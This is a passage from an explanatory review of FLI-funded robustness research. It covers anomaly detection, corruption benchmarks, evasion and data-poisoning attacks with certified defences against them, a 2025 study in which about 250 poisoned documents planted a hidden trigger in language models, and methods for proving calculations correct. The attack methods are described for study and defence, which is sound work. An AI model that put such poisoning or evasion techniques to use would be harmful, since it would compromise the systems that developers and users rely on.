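The system must also respond when the detector raises an alarm. Dietterich suggested that a car might slow down and pull over, and that removing energy from a system is usually a good idea. But he added that braking hard for a blanket of snow on an icy road could cause a crash. He planned to extend the method to agents that look several steps ahead and ask for help before entering a state the detector rates as alien.

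In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, a related paper that FLI does not list, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained detectors on a large, varied collection of unusual examples. This made the detectors better at flagging kinds of anomaly that were not in their training data. They also warn against relying on probability alone, because some advanced models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to their training photographs.

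### The corruption benchmark

A vision system also has to recognise familiar objects in bad conditions, since a detector that raised the alarm at every foggy photograph would be little use in a car. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard test of this ability. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge an FLI grant without giving its number, but it is probably Dietterich's. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), paired the same test with a dataset of icons in different styles, which they later dropped.

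The test, ImageNet-C, starts from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Software applies 15 kinds of damage to them, including random noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Researchers must not train on these corruptions, and Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra kinds for use during development. For each kind *c*, a network's corruption error is its total error over the five levels divided by that of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

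CE(*c*) = Σ error of the network / Σ error of AlexNet

The average over the 15 kinds is the mean corruption error. A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures how much error the corruption adds. Suppose that fog raises AlexNet's error from 44% to 79% and a newer network's from 24% to 61%. The newer network's corruption error is 61/79, or 77%, because it makes fewer errors in fog than AlexNet. Its relative corruption error is 37/35, or 106%, because fog raises its error by slightly more.

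Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same pattern in real networks. The table gives their results, with the last two columns as percentages of AlexNet's.

| Network | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
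| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, networks made far fewer mistakes on clean images but became no better at withstanding damage to the images. Later designs improved on both, and larger networks did better than smaller ones in the same family. Training a ResNet-50 on additional images redrawn in artistic styles also helped, cutting its mean corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3%.

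A companion test, ImageNet-P, checks whether a network's answer stays the same while an image changes very slightly from frame to frame. ResNet-18, a smaller network, changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the image was gradually rescaled. One method designed to resist adversarial examples had failed against determined attackers, yet it cut these changes of answer by 41% on a smaller version of the test. Resistance to accidents and resistance to attack are therefore different properties, and a method can sometimes improve one while failing at the other.

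ImageNet-C became a common test for image classifiers, and researchers built others like it. Their main weakness is that results depend on which corruptions the designers include. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that two corruptions overlap when networks that withstand one tend to withstand the other, and that benchmarks should account for this. ImageNet-C includes three kinds of noise, and for each of the seven networks in its main results, the three noise scores are within about six points of each other. A method that handles noise therefore gets credit three times. The corruptions are also all generated by software, and simulated fog only approximates fog on a road.

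Larger networks trained on many more images have since made far fewer errors on ImageNet-C, so it is no longer a demanding test for the best models. It is also hard to say whether the corruptions are still new to those models, because they learn from huge numbers of web images, many blurred or heavily compressed. The benchmark measures only accuracy, so a network could do well on it and still be confident in every mistake.

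### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention in 2026

Anomaly detection is easiest to apply where engineers can collect a fair sample of the conditions of use, as the makers of cars and factory equipment often can. It fits language models less well, because it is hard to define an unfamiliar input. A question about a drug that does not exist may use ordinary words in an ordinary order, so it would get a normal anomaly score, and the model might still invent a dose. Much of the research on language models is therefore about estimating whether the answer is correct, whatever the question looks like.

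One common method is to ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement between its answers as a warning. This resembles Steinhardt and Liang's use of agreement, but answers from one model are far from independent. A model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it every time. Comparing models from different companies helps somewhat, but they learn from overlapping parts of the web and can share mistakes.

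Scoring also affects how often a model abstains. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 9, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. To follow this rule, the model needs a reliable estimate of that chance.

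Developers train language models to decline some questions, but in 2026 the models still confidently give false answers. They also have no guarantee like that of Khani and colleagues, which holds only if the true rule is known to be among the models being considered. Engineers could nearly meet that condition for the words in a few hundred questions about geography. For open-ended conversation, nobody knows how to write down such a set of models or how to check that its members agree.

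## Can learning systems be protected against deliberate attack?

An attacker looks for the inputs that a defence misses, so a method that handles fog or an unknown insect can still fail against a deliberate attack. Rubinstein planned software that would find such weaknesses before an attacker did. Li tried to detect altered inputs as they arrived. Liang's laboratory, whose grant mainly concerned changed conditions and failure detection, proved limits on the damage that any attacker of a given strength could do.

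### Rubinstein's plan

An attacker can alter an input to a trained model, which is called evasion, or poison the training data. Rubinstein told VICE in July 2015 (*We Spoke to a Researcher Working to Stop AI from Killing Us*) that neither attack requires a bug in the code, because the attacker misleads the learning algorithm.

His technical abstract, in Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein* (2016), treats both attacks as optimisation problems. For evasion, let *f*(*x*) be a classifier's score for input *x*, with the sign of the score giving the answer, and let δ be the attacker's change. The attacker solves

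minimise ‖δ‖₁ subject to sign *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ sign *f*(*x*)

where ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the individual changes. In poisoning, the attacker chooses training examples to make the finished model's error as large as possible. That is harder, because the attacker has to work out what model the training would produce from each possible choice.

Rubinstein proposed to solve both with projected subgradient steps. A subgradient is a slope that also works for functions with corners, which are common in deep networks. At each step, the program works out how the attacker's goal changes with each number the attacker controls, and changes all of them slightly in the direction that best serves that goal. It then returns any forbidden value to the nearest permitted one. If pixels must lie between 0 and 1 and a step takes one from 0.98 to 1.03, the program sets it to 1.

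The slopes would come from automatic differentiation, software that follows a program's arithmetic and applies the chain rule of calculus to each operation. In principle, the same tool could attack any model written as code. Rubinstein thought the existing tools were too theoretical and left too much mathematics to security staff.

By September 2016 his group had built a demonstration that altered a photograph of one face until a recognition program mistook it for another. Kumar lists no publications from the grant and names no released tool, so that page gives no evidence that the main promised output ever appeared. Other groups did release such software, including Foolbox, a library that Li's team later used to test its detector.

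*Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) studied the same kind of attack. The paper does not acknowledge the FLI grant, so it is related work. It shows why a failed attack is weak evidence of security. Han and Rubinstein attacked support vector machines whose scores depend on an input's distance from certain training examples. A setting called γ controls how quickly each example's influence fades with distance. When γ is large, the score is almost flat between categories, so an attack that follows the slope gets stuck.

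The experiment tested whether a classifier could be made to mistake handwritten 1s for 2s. With the classifier's γ parameter at 0.05, the standard attack succeeded every time. It succeeded 36% of the time at 0.125 and 1.5% of the time at 0.5. The classifier's ordinary accuracy stayed between 98.6% and 99.5%. A developer who relied on this test would have thought the version with γ at 0.5 nearly secure.

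With all ten digits and γ at 0.5, the standard attack fooled the classifier on about 24% of images. A different attack by Han and Rubinstein succeeded on all of them, with changes of about the same size. The standard attack is designed only to lower the score of the current answer, but this may lower the other scores too. If the top two scores fall from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.2, the answer stays the same. The new attack lowers the ratio of the top score to the second. It works best when both scores are positive. On another set of digits, where the second score was negative, it succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 38% for the standard attack.

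An attacker can succeed without access to the target classifier. Han and Rubinstein prepared attacks on one classifier and used them on others trained on different images, and between 65% and 72% of the attacks still worked.

Rubinstein has stayed in the field. His University of Melbourne page, *Prof Ben Rubinstein*, lists a 2025 research contract on attacks and defences in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error.

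### Li's detector

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Almost every combination of those numbers looks like static, and real photographs occupy only a thin, curved region called a sub-manifold. Li's abstract, in Kumar's *AI Researcher Fuxin Li* (2016), proposed to estimate a network's confidence from how far an input lies from the region where the network works well. This distance is hard to measure because the number of examples needed to map a region can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which here runs to thousands.

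The main result was a detector for adversarial examples, one kind of unfamiliar input. Li and Li (2016) acknowledge two FLI grants by number in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*. Fuxin Li had by then moved to Oregon State University, where Xin Li also worked.

Li and Li began by comparing 50,000 ordinary photographs with 4,000 altered ones inside a trained network. They used principal component analysis, a standard technique that ranks the directions in a set of data from most variation to least. Along the first two directions, the altered images looked ordinary. Along some of the last, they lay as much as five or ten standard deviations from the average. A classifier that used these outliers separated the two groups with over 99% accuracy, but Li and Li rejected it because those directions have almost no effect on the network's answer.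 An attacker who knew of the test could therefore remove the outliers and still fool the network.

Li and Li's final method uses the network's filters, each of which detects a small pattern, such as an edge, and produces a new image showing where the pattern occurs. For each of these new images, they recorded the largest and smallest pixel values, the quartiles and a summary of the principal components. A series of simple classifiers then examined the layers in order, each clearing the input images that were plainly normal and passing the rest on. Misses accumulate along the series: if each of nine stages keeps 98% of the altered images, only 83% reach the end.

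The detector was right 83.4% of the time on AlexNet and 90.7% on VGG-16, a deeper network. It reached 97.3% on images from an attack it had never seen, probably because those images looked nothing like photographs. FLI's publicity was more flattering: *Making Deep Learning More Robust* (Marquart, 2017) gives an accuracy above 96%, but Kumar makes clear that this figure is the area under a curve. It measures the chance that the detector scores a random altered image as more suspicious than a random normal one, and it is usually higher than accuracy.

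Both articles also report that the detector can catch 90% of altered images while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of normal ones. These rates are impressive when half the images are altered, but if only one in 1,000 is, a 10% false alarm rate produces about 100 false alarms for each attack caught.

Li and Li also worked out when a network should abstain. Let *p* be the probability that an input is adversarial, *e* the network's usual error rate, *e*_q its error rate on adversarial inputs and *e*_a the cost of abstaining. The network should answer only if

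(1 − *p*)*e* + *p e*_q < *e*_a

If the network is wrong on 20% of ordinary images and nearly all altered ones, and abstaining is half as bad as a mistake, it should abstain when the probability *p* that an image has been altered exceeds about 38%. The detector estimates *p* but not *e*, the chance that the network is wrong about a particular ordinary photograph, so it covers only part of the problem named in Li's project title.

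Once the detector had found an altered image, averaging each pixel with its neighbours often undid the damage. The share of altered images with the right answer among the network's top five guesses rose from almost zero to 73%, compared with 86.5% for the originals.

Li and Li expected their detector to be hard to attack because gradients cannot pass through statistics such as quartiles. But in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten detection methods, including this one, and defeated them all by changing the function that the attack optimises. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports that one set of attacks broke seven defences of other kinds presented at a leading conference in 2018, and that an earlier defence had lasted only five days.

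### A limit on the damage from poisoned data

Liang's group tried to escape this race between attackers and defenders by proving a bound that holds for every attack within stated limits. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang did this for poisoning in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). They thank FLI for a grant, but FLI's page on Liang's project does not list the paper.

They assume that the defender starts with *n* clean examples and that the attacker adds ε*n* more, where ε is a fixed fraction. The attacker wants to raise the model's average error. The attacker knows the clean data and the defender's algorithm but cannot change existing examples, much as a stranger can post a false review but not edit other people's. The defender deletes examples that lie too far from the centre of their category and trains on the rest.

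The bound takes three steps. Choose any comparison model θ.

1. The trained model has the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together, so its total is no higher than θ's.
2. The loss is never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean examples alone is no higher than its total.
3. For a fixed θ, the attacker can do no better than put every poisoned example at the single point where θ does worst, among the points that the defender would keep.

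Together these give

loss on clean data ≤ (average clean loss of θ) + ε × (worst loss of θ on any point the defender keeps)

If a model θ has an average loss of 0.02 on clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any point an attacker could add, then an attacker who adds poisoned data equal to 30% of the clean data cannot push the loss above 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. The bound holds for any θ, so the defender can search for the θ that makes it smallest. The algorithm repeatedly finds the worst point for the current θ and adjusts θ to reduce the loss there. The points it finds also form a real attack, and the gap between the bound and the damage from that attack is the most by which the bound could overstate the danger.

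The main results are for classifiers that separate two categories. The last two columns give the error after poisoning, first for an ideal defender who knows each category's true centre and then for one who must estimate it from the poisoned data.

| Task | Clean examples | Poison added | Error without poison | Ideal defender | Realistic defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
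| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |
| Positive and negative film reviews | 25,000 | 3% | 12% | 23% | not tested |

Steinhardt and colleagues certified that the ideal defender's error could not exceed 7% on the digits and 10% on the photographs. The realistic defender does much worse because the poison moves the estimated centres, so it accepts examples it should delete. Both image tasks remained safe when the attacker added 5% poisoned data or less. The film reviews were easy to attack even with an ideal defender. They contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, so an attacker has many ways to write a harmful review that looks normal. Adding 750 reviews was enough to almost double the error.

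These certificates are approximate because they assume that the error on the training data is close to the error on new data, and that deleting outliers does little harm to the clean examples. Calculating them also requires the clean data, which a defender under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend the method for choosing a defence at the design stage, and say that it does not guarantee the performance of a system in use. The proof also requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function, which deep networks lack. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), a later paper from the same laboratory, reports attacks that defeat defences that rely on deleting suspicious data.

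### A limit on the damage from altered inputs

The group also studied evasion. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the network and can change every pixel by up to ε. The paper's connection with the FLI grant is less certain, as FLI's page does not list it either.

Small changes to many pixels can together reverse a linear classifier's answer. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the worst attack moves each pixel by ε in the direction that pushes the score toward the wrong answer, so the score changes by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.02 and ε at 0.1, the change is 0.1 × 0.02 × 784, or about 1.6.

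In a deep network the slope varies from place to place. Let *f*(*x*) be the score of a wrong answer minus the score of the right one, so that an attack succeeds when *f* rises above zero. Then for every permitted alteration *x̃*,

*f*(*x̃*) ≤ *f*(*x*) + ε × (largest total slope anywhere within the permitted range)

Earlier defences often reduced the slope only at the training images. Suppose *f* is −2 at some image and the total slope there is 5. If ε is 0.1, an attacker would seem able to raise *f* only to −1.5. But if the slope reaches 30 a short distance away, the bound is −2 + 3 = 1, and the image is not certified. The method cannot rule out an attack in this case, but there may not be one.

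Finding the largest slope exactly is too hard, even for a network with one hidden layer, the only kind the paper covers. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem, a semidefinite program, whose answer is never too low. It replaces numbers with arrows. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* lie between −1 and 1, and we want the largest value of −(*ab* + *bc* + *ca*). That value is 1, reached for example when *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = −1. If *a*, *b* and *c* are instead arrows of length 1, and each product is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart give 1.5. Every solution with numbers is also a solution with arrows, so the second maximum can't be lower than the first. The arrow problem overestimates the answer by 0.5 here, but computers can solve such problems efficiently.

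The program needs to run only once per network for each pair of answers. An image is certified if the right answer beats every rival by more than the required lead the program computes. This lead is proportional to ε, so it doubles if an attacker may change pixels twice as much. Raghunathan and colleagues also included the bound in training, which trained the network to be easy to certify.

They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and ε was 0.1. The network misclassified 4.2% of the unaltered images, and the certificate showed that no permitted attack could raise its error above 35%. So at least 6,500 images were safe from every permitted attack, including attacks not yet invented. The other 3,500 might or might not have been vulnerable.

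Testing a network with known attacks gives only a lower bound on its worst-case error. If the best known attack fools the network on 15% of images, the worst-case error is at least 15%, and a better attack may raise that figure. A certificate of 35% means that the worst-case error is at most 35%. Training against known attacks reduces the lower bound, but the worst-case error may stay high if those attacks merely work badly on the new network, as they did on Han and Rubinstein's classifiers.

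### Limits and replies

The first objection is that the certified network was less accurate on normal images. It made at least twice as many mistakes as ordinary small networks, which misread under 2% of MNIST digits. Training against a bound that is far too high makes this worse by producing an overcautious model, as *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out.

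In their second 2018 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues reduced the problem with a tighter bound for networks of any depth. Most modern networks use a unit that outputs *z* = max(*x*, 0). The paper replaced this formula with three conditions: *z* is at least 0, *z* is at least *x*, and *z*(*z* − *x*) = 0. The last condition forces *z* to equal either 0 or *x*, and the first two select the larger. The new bound also gave useful certificates for networks that others had trained without it in mind. The 2020 paper proved that the bound is generally exact for one hidden layer but usually too cautious for several.

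Exact methods are not conservative in this way because they search every case. In 2017 they could take hours to check one image on a network of about 100 hidden units. At three hours each, checking the 10,000 MNIST test images would take more than three years on one machine.

Another objection is that real attackers are not limited to changing each pixel by at most ε. They can rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign, and both change some pixels by more than that. Raghunathan and colleagues accept that the limit is only a stand-in for "imperceptible", which is hard to define. They reply that nobody knew how to build an accurate image classifier that resisted even simple attacks within this limit, so it made sense to start there. The certificate also shows only that the network's answer stays the same, so if the network misreads a new image, the certificate guarantees that it will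 misread the altered versions in the same way.

### Larger models and poisoned language models

Size became less of an obstacle when researchers stopped analysing a network's internals. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to an image thousands of times, runs the network on each copy and reports the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a share *p* of the votes, no change smaller than

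*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, and *R* is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ at 0.5 and *p* at 84%, *R* is about 0.5. The proof treats the network as a black box, so it applies to a network of any size.

They certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet photographs against changes of up to 0.5, and Carlini and others raised this to 71% in 2022. Spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 numbers, a change of 0.5 alters each by only about a third of one brightness level out of 255. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because it relies on a sample of noisy copies. Running the network thousands of times for one answer takes too much computation for most uses.

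For the language models of 2026, the main difficulty is defining what the attacker may do. A person who wants a chatbot to break its rules can rewrite the whole request, and no bound ε describes all possible rewordings. Researchers can certify robustness in narrow cases, such as when an attacker alters a limited number of characters, but these cases leave out most of the ways people manipulate chatbots.

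Steinhardt and colleagues measured a poisoning attacker's strength as a fraction of the training data, so an equally strong attack on a larger training set required proportionally more poisoned data. *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model was nearly constant. About 250 were enough to plant a hidden trigger phrase that made models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters produce gibberish, although the largest had learned from over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

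The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker who needed 3%, as in the film review experiment, would have had to supply almost 20,000 times as much. A defender can't rely on the size of the web to dilute an attack, since one person could publish 250 pages.

The result is consistent with the 2017 bound, which limits average error. A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally on nearly all text, so its average error barely changes. Steinhardt and colleagues had concentrated on attacks that damage a model as a whole and left out attacks on particular inputs. A certificate for language models would have to cover the error on inputs containing a trigger the defender has never seen. The 2025 experiment used a fairly harmless behaviour and models much smaller than the leading ones, so it remains open whether 250 documents would be enough to plant something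 more dangerous in the leading models.

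## Can an AI system's calculations be proved correct?

Ermon and Aiken studied whether a calculation gives the right result when no one is attacking the system. Ermon looked for a guarantee about the answer, such as a proof that an estimate lies close to the true value. Aiken looked for a proof that a program's code does what its mathematics requires. Unlike them, Platzer and Kumar studied whether an agent's actions are safe.

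### Why probabilities are hard to calculate

A system that reasons with probabilities needs a model that gives a weight to every possible situation. Ermon's lecture slides, *Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees*, use a small model with three variables: whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on and whether the grass is wet. To find the probability of wet grass, a program adds up the weights of the situations with wet grass and divides by the total weight of all situations.

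Three yes-or-no variables have eight possible combinations of values, and a thousand have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Exact methods avoid listing them all by splitting the problem into parts that barely affect each other, but this stops working when most of the variables are connected.

Engineers therefore approximate. A sampling program examines some situations at random and extrapolates to the rest. If only 10⁶⁰ of the 10³⁰⁰ situations have any weight, a random guess has a 10⁻²⁴⁰ chance of hitting one. Better samplers move in small steps between similar, likely situations, but they can stay in one cluster for a very long time, and the user has no sign that others exist.

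Variational methods replace the model with the closest member of a simpler family. The simplest family, called mean field, treats all the variables as independent. Suppose a model has 50 pairs of binary variables, and the two variables in each pair must match. The model then allows 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. Independent variables are certain to match only if each has a fixed value, so the best mean field approximation picks a single combination and estimates the number of allowed combinations as 1.

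Ermon accepts small errors. The difference between 0.546780 and 0.546781 rarely matters, but the difference between 0.01 and 0.96 usually does. With either kind of approximation, the user cannot tell whether the program's error is small or large.

### Counting by hashing

If all the allowed situations have equal weight, adding up the weights means counting the solutions of a logical formula, which computer scientists call model counting. This is believed to be much harder than finding one solution. By Ermon's account, programs for finding one solution, called SAT solvers, went from handling about 100 variables in the early 1990s to a million some 25 years later. His approach uses these solvers to count.

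He explains the idea using the example of a crowded hall. Everyone raises a hand and tosses a coin, and those who get tails lower their hands. The rest keep tossing until no hands are left. Each round removes about half the hands, so a hall with *M* people takes roughly log₂ *M* rounds, and the number of rounds gives an estimate of *M*.

Solutions can't toss coins, because nobody has listed them. A random parity constraint has the same effect. The program includes each variable in the constraint with probability ½, and tosses one more coin to decide whether the number of true variables among them must be odd or even. One such constraint is

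*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₃ ⊕ *x*₄ ⊕ *x*₇ ⊕ *x*₁₀ = 1

which holds when an odd number of the five are true. Any given solution has a 50% chance of satisfying a random constraint. The program adds several constraints to the formula and asks the solver whether any solution is left.

Suppose the formula has 1,024 solutions. On average, one constraint leaves 512, two leave 256, and ten leave 1,024/2¹⁰ = 1. In any single attempt, ten constraints might leave three solutions or none, so the program makes many attempts with new constraints and checks whether most attempts leave at least one solution.

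| Constraints | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | at least 80% |
| 9 | 2 | at least 66% |
| 10 | 1 | at least 50% |
| 11 | 0.5 | at most 50% |
| 12 | 0.25 | at most 25% |

With enough attempts, most will leave at least one solution at nine constraints and most will leave none at twelve. The largest number of constraints that usually leaves a solution is then 9, 10 or 11, and the program reports 512, 1,024 or 2,048. The lower limits in the table need only pairwise independence, which means that whether one solution remains does not change the probability that any other given solution remains, though the outcomes for three or more solutions may be linked.

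In general, this method gives a count within a factor of 16 of the truth, with whatever probability the user chooses. The user can narrow the factor by counting several copies of the problem at once. Four copies have *M*⁴ solutions, and a factor of 16 on *M*⁴ is a factor of 2 on *M*, but the problem to be solved is four times as large. When situations have unequal weights, the program uses the solver to find the heaviest survivor instead of any survivor. All of this assumes that the solver is right when it reports that no solution exists.

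### Why short constraints matter

Ermon had published the weighted version in 2013, before the grant, but it was slow. In a formula with 1,000 variables, an average parity constraint contains 500 of them. A SAT solver works by fixing variables one at a time and ruling out values that no longer fit, and a constraint on 500 variables rules out nothing until the solver has fixed 499 of them. Writing a parity constraint on *k* variables as ordinary logical clauses takes 2^(*k*−1) clauses, so ten variables need 512 clauses and 500 need more than any computer could store. Parity constraints on their own are easy to solve by the method used for simultaneous equations, but they are hard to solve in combination with the original formula.

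Shorter constraints are easier to solve, but they can fail to separate the solutions. For example, a formula might have 1,000 variables and 4,096 solutions that differ in only 12 of the variables. If each variable enters a constraint with probability 1%, a constraint has about ten variables and an 89% chance of missing all 12, in which case it keeps or removes all the solutions together. Two of these short constraints remove every solution in more than two-thirds of attempts, so the program would stop there and report 2 solutions instead of 4,096. A full-length constraint has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of missing all 12.

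Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2014) proposed constraints containing fewer than half the variables in *Low-density Parity Constraints for Hashing-Based Discrete Integration*, but did not settle how short they could be. Zhao, Chaturapruek and colleagues (2015) answered that question in *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting*, funded by FLI grant 2015-143902. They proved that when the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables *n*, a length of order log *n* is both necessary and sufficient. To prove that shorter constraints fail, they used the same kind of formula as in the example above, whose solutions differ in only a few variables. With fewer constraints, the length known to be enough is greater.

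Zhao and colleagues also showed how to learn something from constraints that are too short. At any length, *m* constraints leave on average |*S*|/2^*m* of the |*S*| solutions, and the chance of at least one survivor cannot exceed that average. So

|*S*| ≥ 2^*m* × (chance that at least one solution survives)

If at least one solution remains 60% of the time after ten constraints are added, the formula has at least 614 solutions. An upper bound is harder to establish, because when no solution remains, the formula may have few solutions or the constraints may have removed a whole cluster at once. The researchers derived an upper bound that allows for clustering and becomes looser as the constraints get shorter.

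In tests, short constraints gave fairly close lower bounds but much looser upper bounds. On a puzzle about arranging pairs of numbers, with 576 variables and about 100,000 solutions, the lower bound was about 71,000 after 21 minutes and the upper bound about 3.1 million after five hours. ApproxMC, a rival program that uses full-length constraints, took 13 hours and estimated 209,000. Another test counted the ways of placing 12 species of finch on 17 sites in the Galápagos with fixed totals for each species and site. The true answer is about 2⁵⁶. Constraints with only about six variables gave a good lower bound of 2⁵³ within ten minutes, but the upper bound of 2¹⁵⁰ was too loose to be of much use.

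### Other constraints, and a repair for mean field

Achim, Sabharwal and Ermon (2016), in *Beyond Parity Constraints*, asked whether some other kind of random constraint would do better. They used Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into simple oscillating parts. In Ermon's summary, a constraint works better the more sensitive it is to noise, meaning the more likely its result is to change when a few of its inputs change. If each variable flips with probability *p*, the parity of *k* variables changes with probability

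½[1 − (1 − 2*p*)^*k*]

With *p* at 1%, that is 9% for ten variables and almost exactly 50% for 500. Long constraints therefore separate even very similar solutions.

Parity is the best choice by this measure, but the constraint also affects how fast a solver runs. An alternative called "tribes" puts the variables into small groups and holds if every member of at least one group has its required value, so a solver can satisfy it by fixing a few variables. On eight test problems in the slides, solving with tribes constraints was 16 to 523 times as fast as with parity constraints. Tribes gave lower bounds that were higher on five problems, lower on two and equal on one.

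Hsu, Achim and Ermon (2015), in *Tight Variational Bounds via Random Projections and I-Projections*, used random constraints to improve mean field. In the example of the 50 pairs, 50 random parity constraints leave about one combination. Mean field can represent a single combination perfectly, and multiplying its answer of 1 by 2⁵⁰ gives roughly the right total. Hsu and colleagues proved that something similar holds for any model. If *Z* is the true total and *n* the number of variables, some number of constraints *m* gives, with high probability,

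*Z* / (32(*n* + 1)) ≤ 2^*m* × (median mean field answer) ≤ 4*Z*

Ordinary mean field has no such limit on its error. With 100 variables, however, the limit still allows an estimate 3,000 times too small. This may be acceptable to a physicist who needs only the logarithm of an astronomically large total. But a probability is one total divided by another, and if each could be wrong by a factor of thousands, a car could not use the result to predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

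The practical method also gives up part of the guarantee. The theorem assumes that the program finds the best possible mean field approximation, but the program searches from random starting points and can stop at a local optimum. Hsu and colleagues say they cannot certify that it has found the best one. For 100 variables and 90% confidence, the theorem requires about 1,800 random sets of constraints, but their tests on grids of magnetic particles used five. On the largest grids, their lower bounds were still hundreds of orders of magnitude better than those from ordinary mean field.

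Ermon had promised FLI "certificates" of accuracy at a scale suitable for autonomous agents. FLI's publication list for the programme includes all three papers and a fourth, on drawing exact samples. Together they explain how far one can shorten the constraints and what one loses by doing so, but none tests an agent.

### Approximate counting after the grant

Hashing became a leading way to count solutions approximately. By 2019 the best programs could handle formulas with half a million variables in under two hours and guarantee, with 99% confidence, a count within a factor of 1.8. Most of this progress came from groups other than Ermon's, and short constraints contributed less than his papers suggested. Agrawal, Bhavishya and Meel (2020) found in *On the Sparsity of XORs in Approximate Model Counting* that the best program with short constraints was still slower than the then-current version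 of ApproxMC, which used long ones. Ermon's group later adapted the constraints to each formula instead of preparing for the worst possible one, as *Adaptive Hashing for Model Counting* (Kuck, Dao and colleagues) describes.

These methods apply where a model's probabilities are explicit sums. In 2019 Teodora Baluta and colleagues used approximate counting to estimate how many inputs make a small neural network with two-valued weights misbehave. A large language model produces its probabilities by running the network once, so there is no sum to check by counting. Ermon's methods do not address the open question of whether those probabilities are right.

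### Why learning software hides its bugs

A disappointing result from a learning system does not necessarily indicate a bug, because nobody knows in advance how well the system should do, whereas a spreadsheet total can be checked by adding up the column again. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) lists other possible causes, including noisy data, a poor choice of model, an unlucky search and rounding errors. These are so common that developers tend to suspect them first. Learning also compensates for mistakes, so an algorithm with a slightly wrong update rule may still improve, only more slowly or to a lower level.

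The paper's real example is Theano, a widely used library for training neural networks. A user reported a model that always failed partway through training. After several experiments and a comparison with other software, Theano's developers agreed that a bug was the most likely explanation. When the paper appeared, nobody had found the cause or knew which other models it affected.

Selsam and colleagues also describe an algebra mistake of the kind that causes such bugs. Many programs need the average of the logarithm of one bell curve over another with mean μ and variance σ². In one dimension the correct formula is

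−½(σ² + μ² + log 2π)

and a developer might write −μ² by mistake. With σ = 1 and μ = 0.1, the correct value is −1.424 and the faulty one is −1.414, a difference that nobody would notice in a noisy training run. With μ = 2, the values are −3.42 and +0.58. A program might therefore behave normally early in training, when μ is small, and go wrong later.

### How Certigrad's developers proved it correct

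Selsam, Liang and David Dill, all at Stanford, built Certigrad, a program for training models that include random steps. They wrote it in Lean, a theorem prover that is also a programming language, so the code, the statement of what it should do and the proof could all be in one place.

Their introductory example is the function log(1 + eˣ), for which a programmer needs the slope. Suppose the programmer writes 1/(1 + eˣ). When asked to prove this correct, Lean applies the rules of calculus and reduces the problem to showing that

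1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This equation is false, and the right-hand side is the correct answer. The two sides are equal when *x* is 0, so a tester who tried only 0 would have passed the faulty code.

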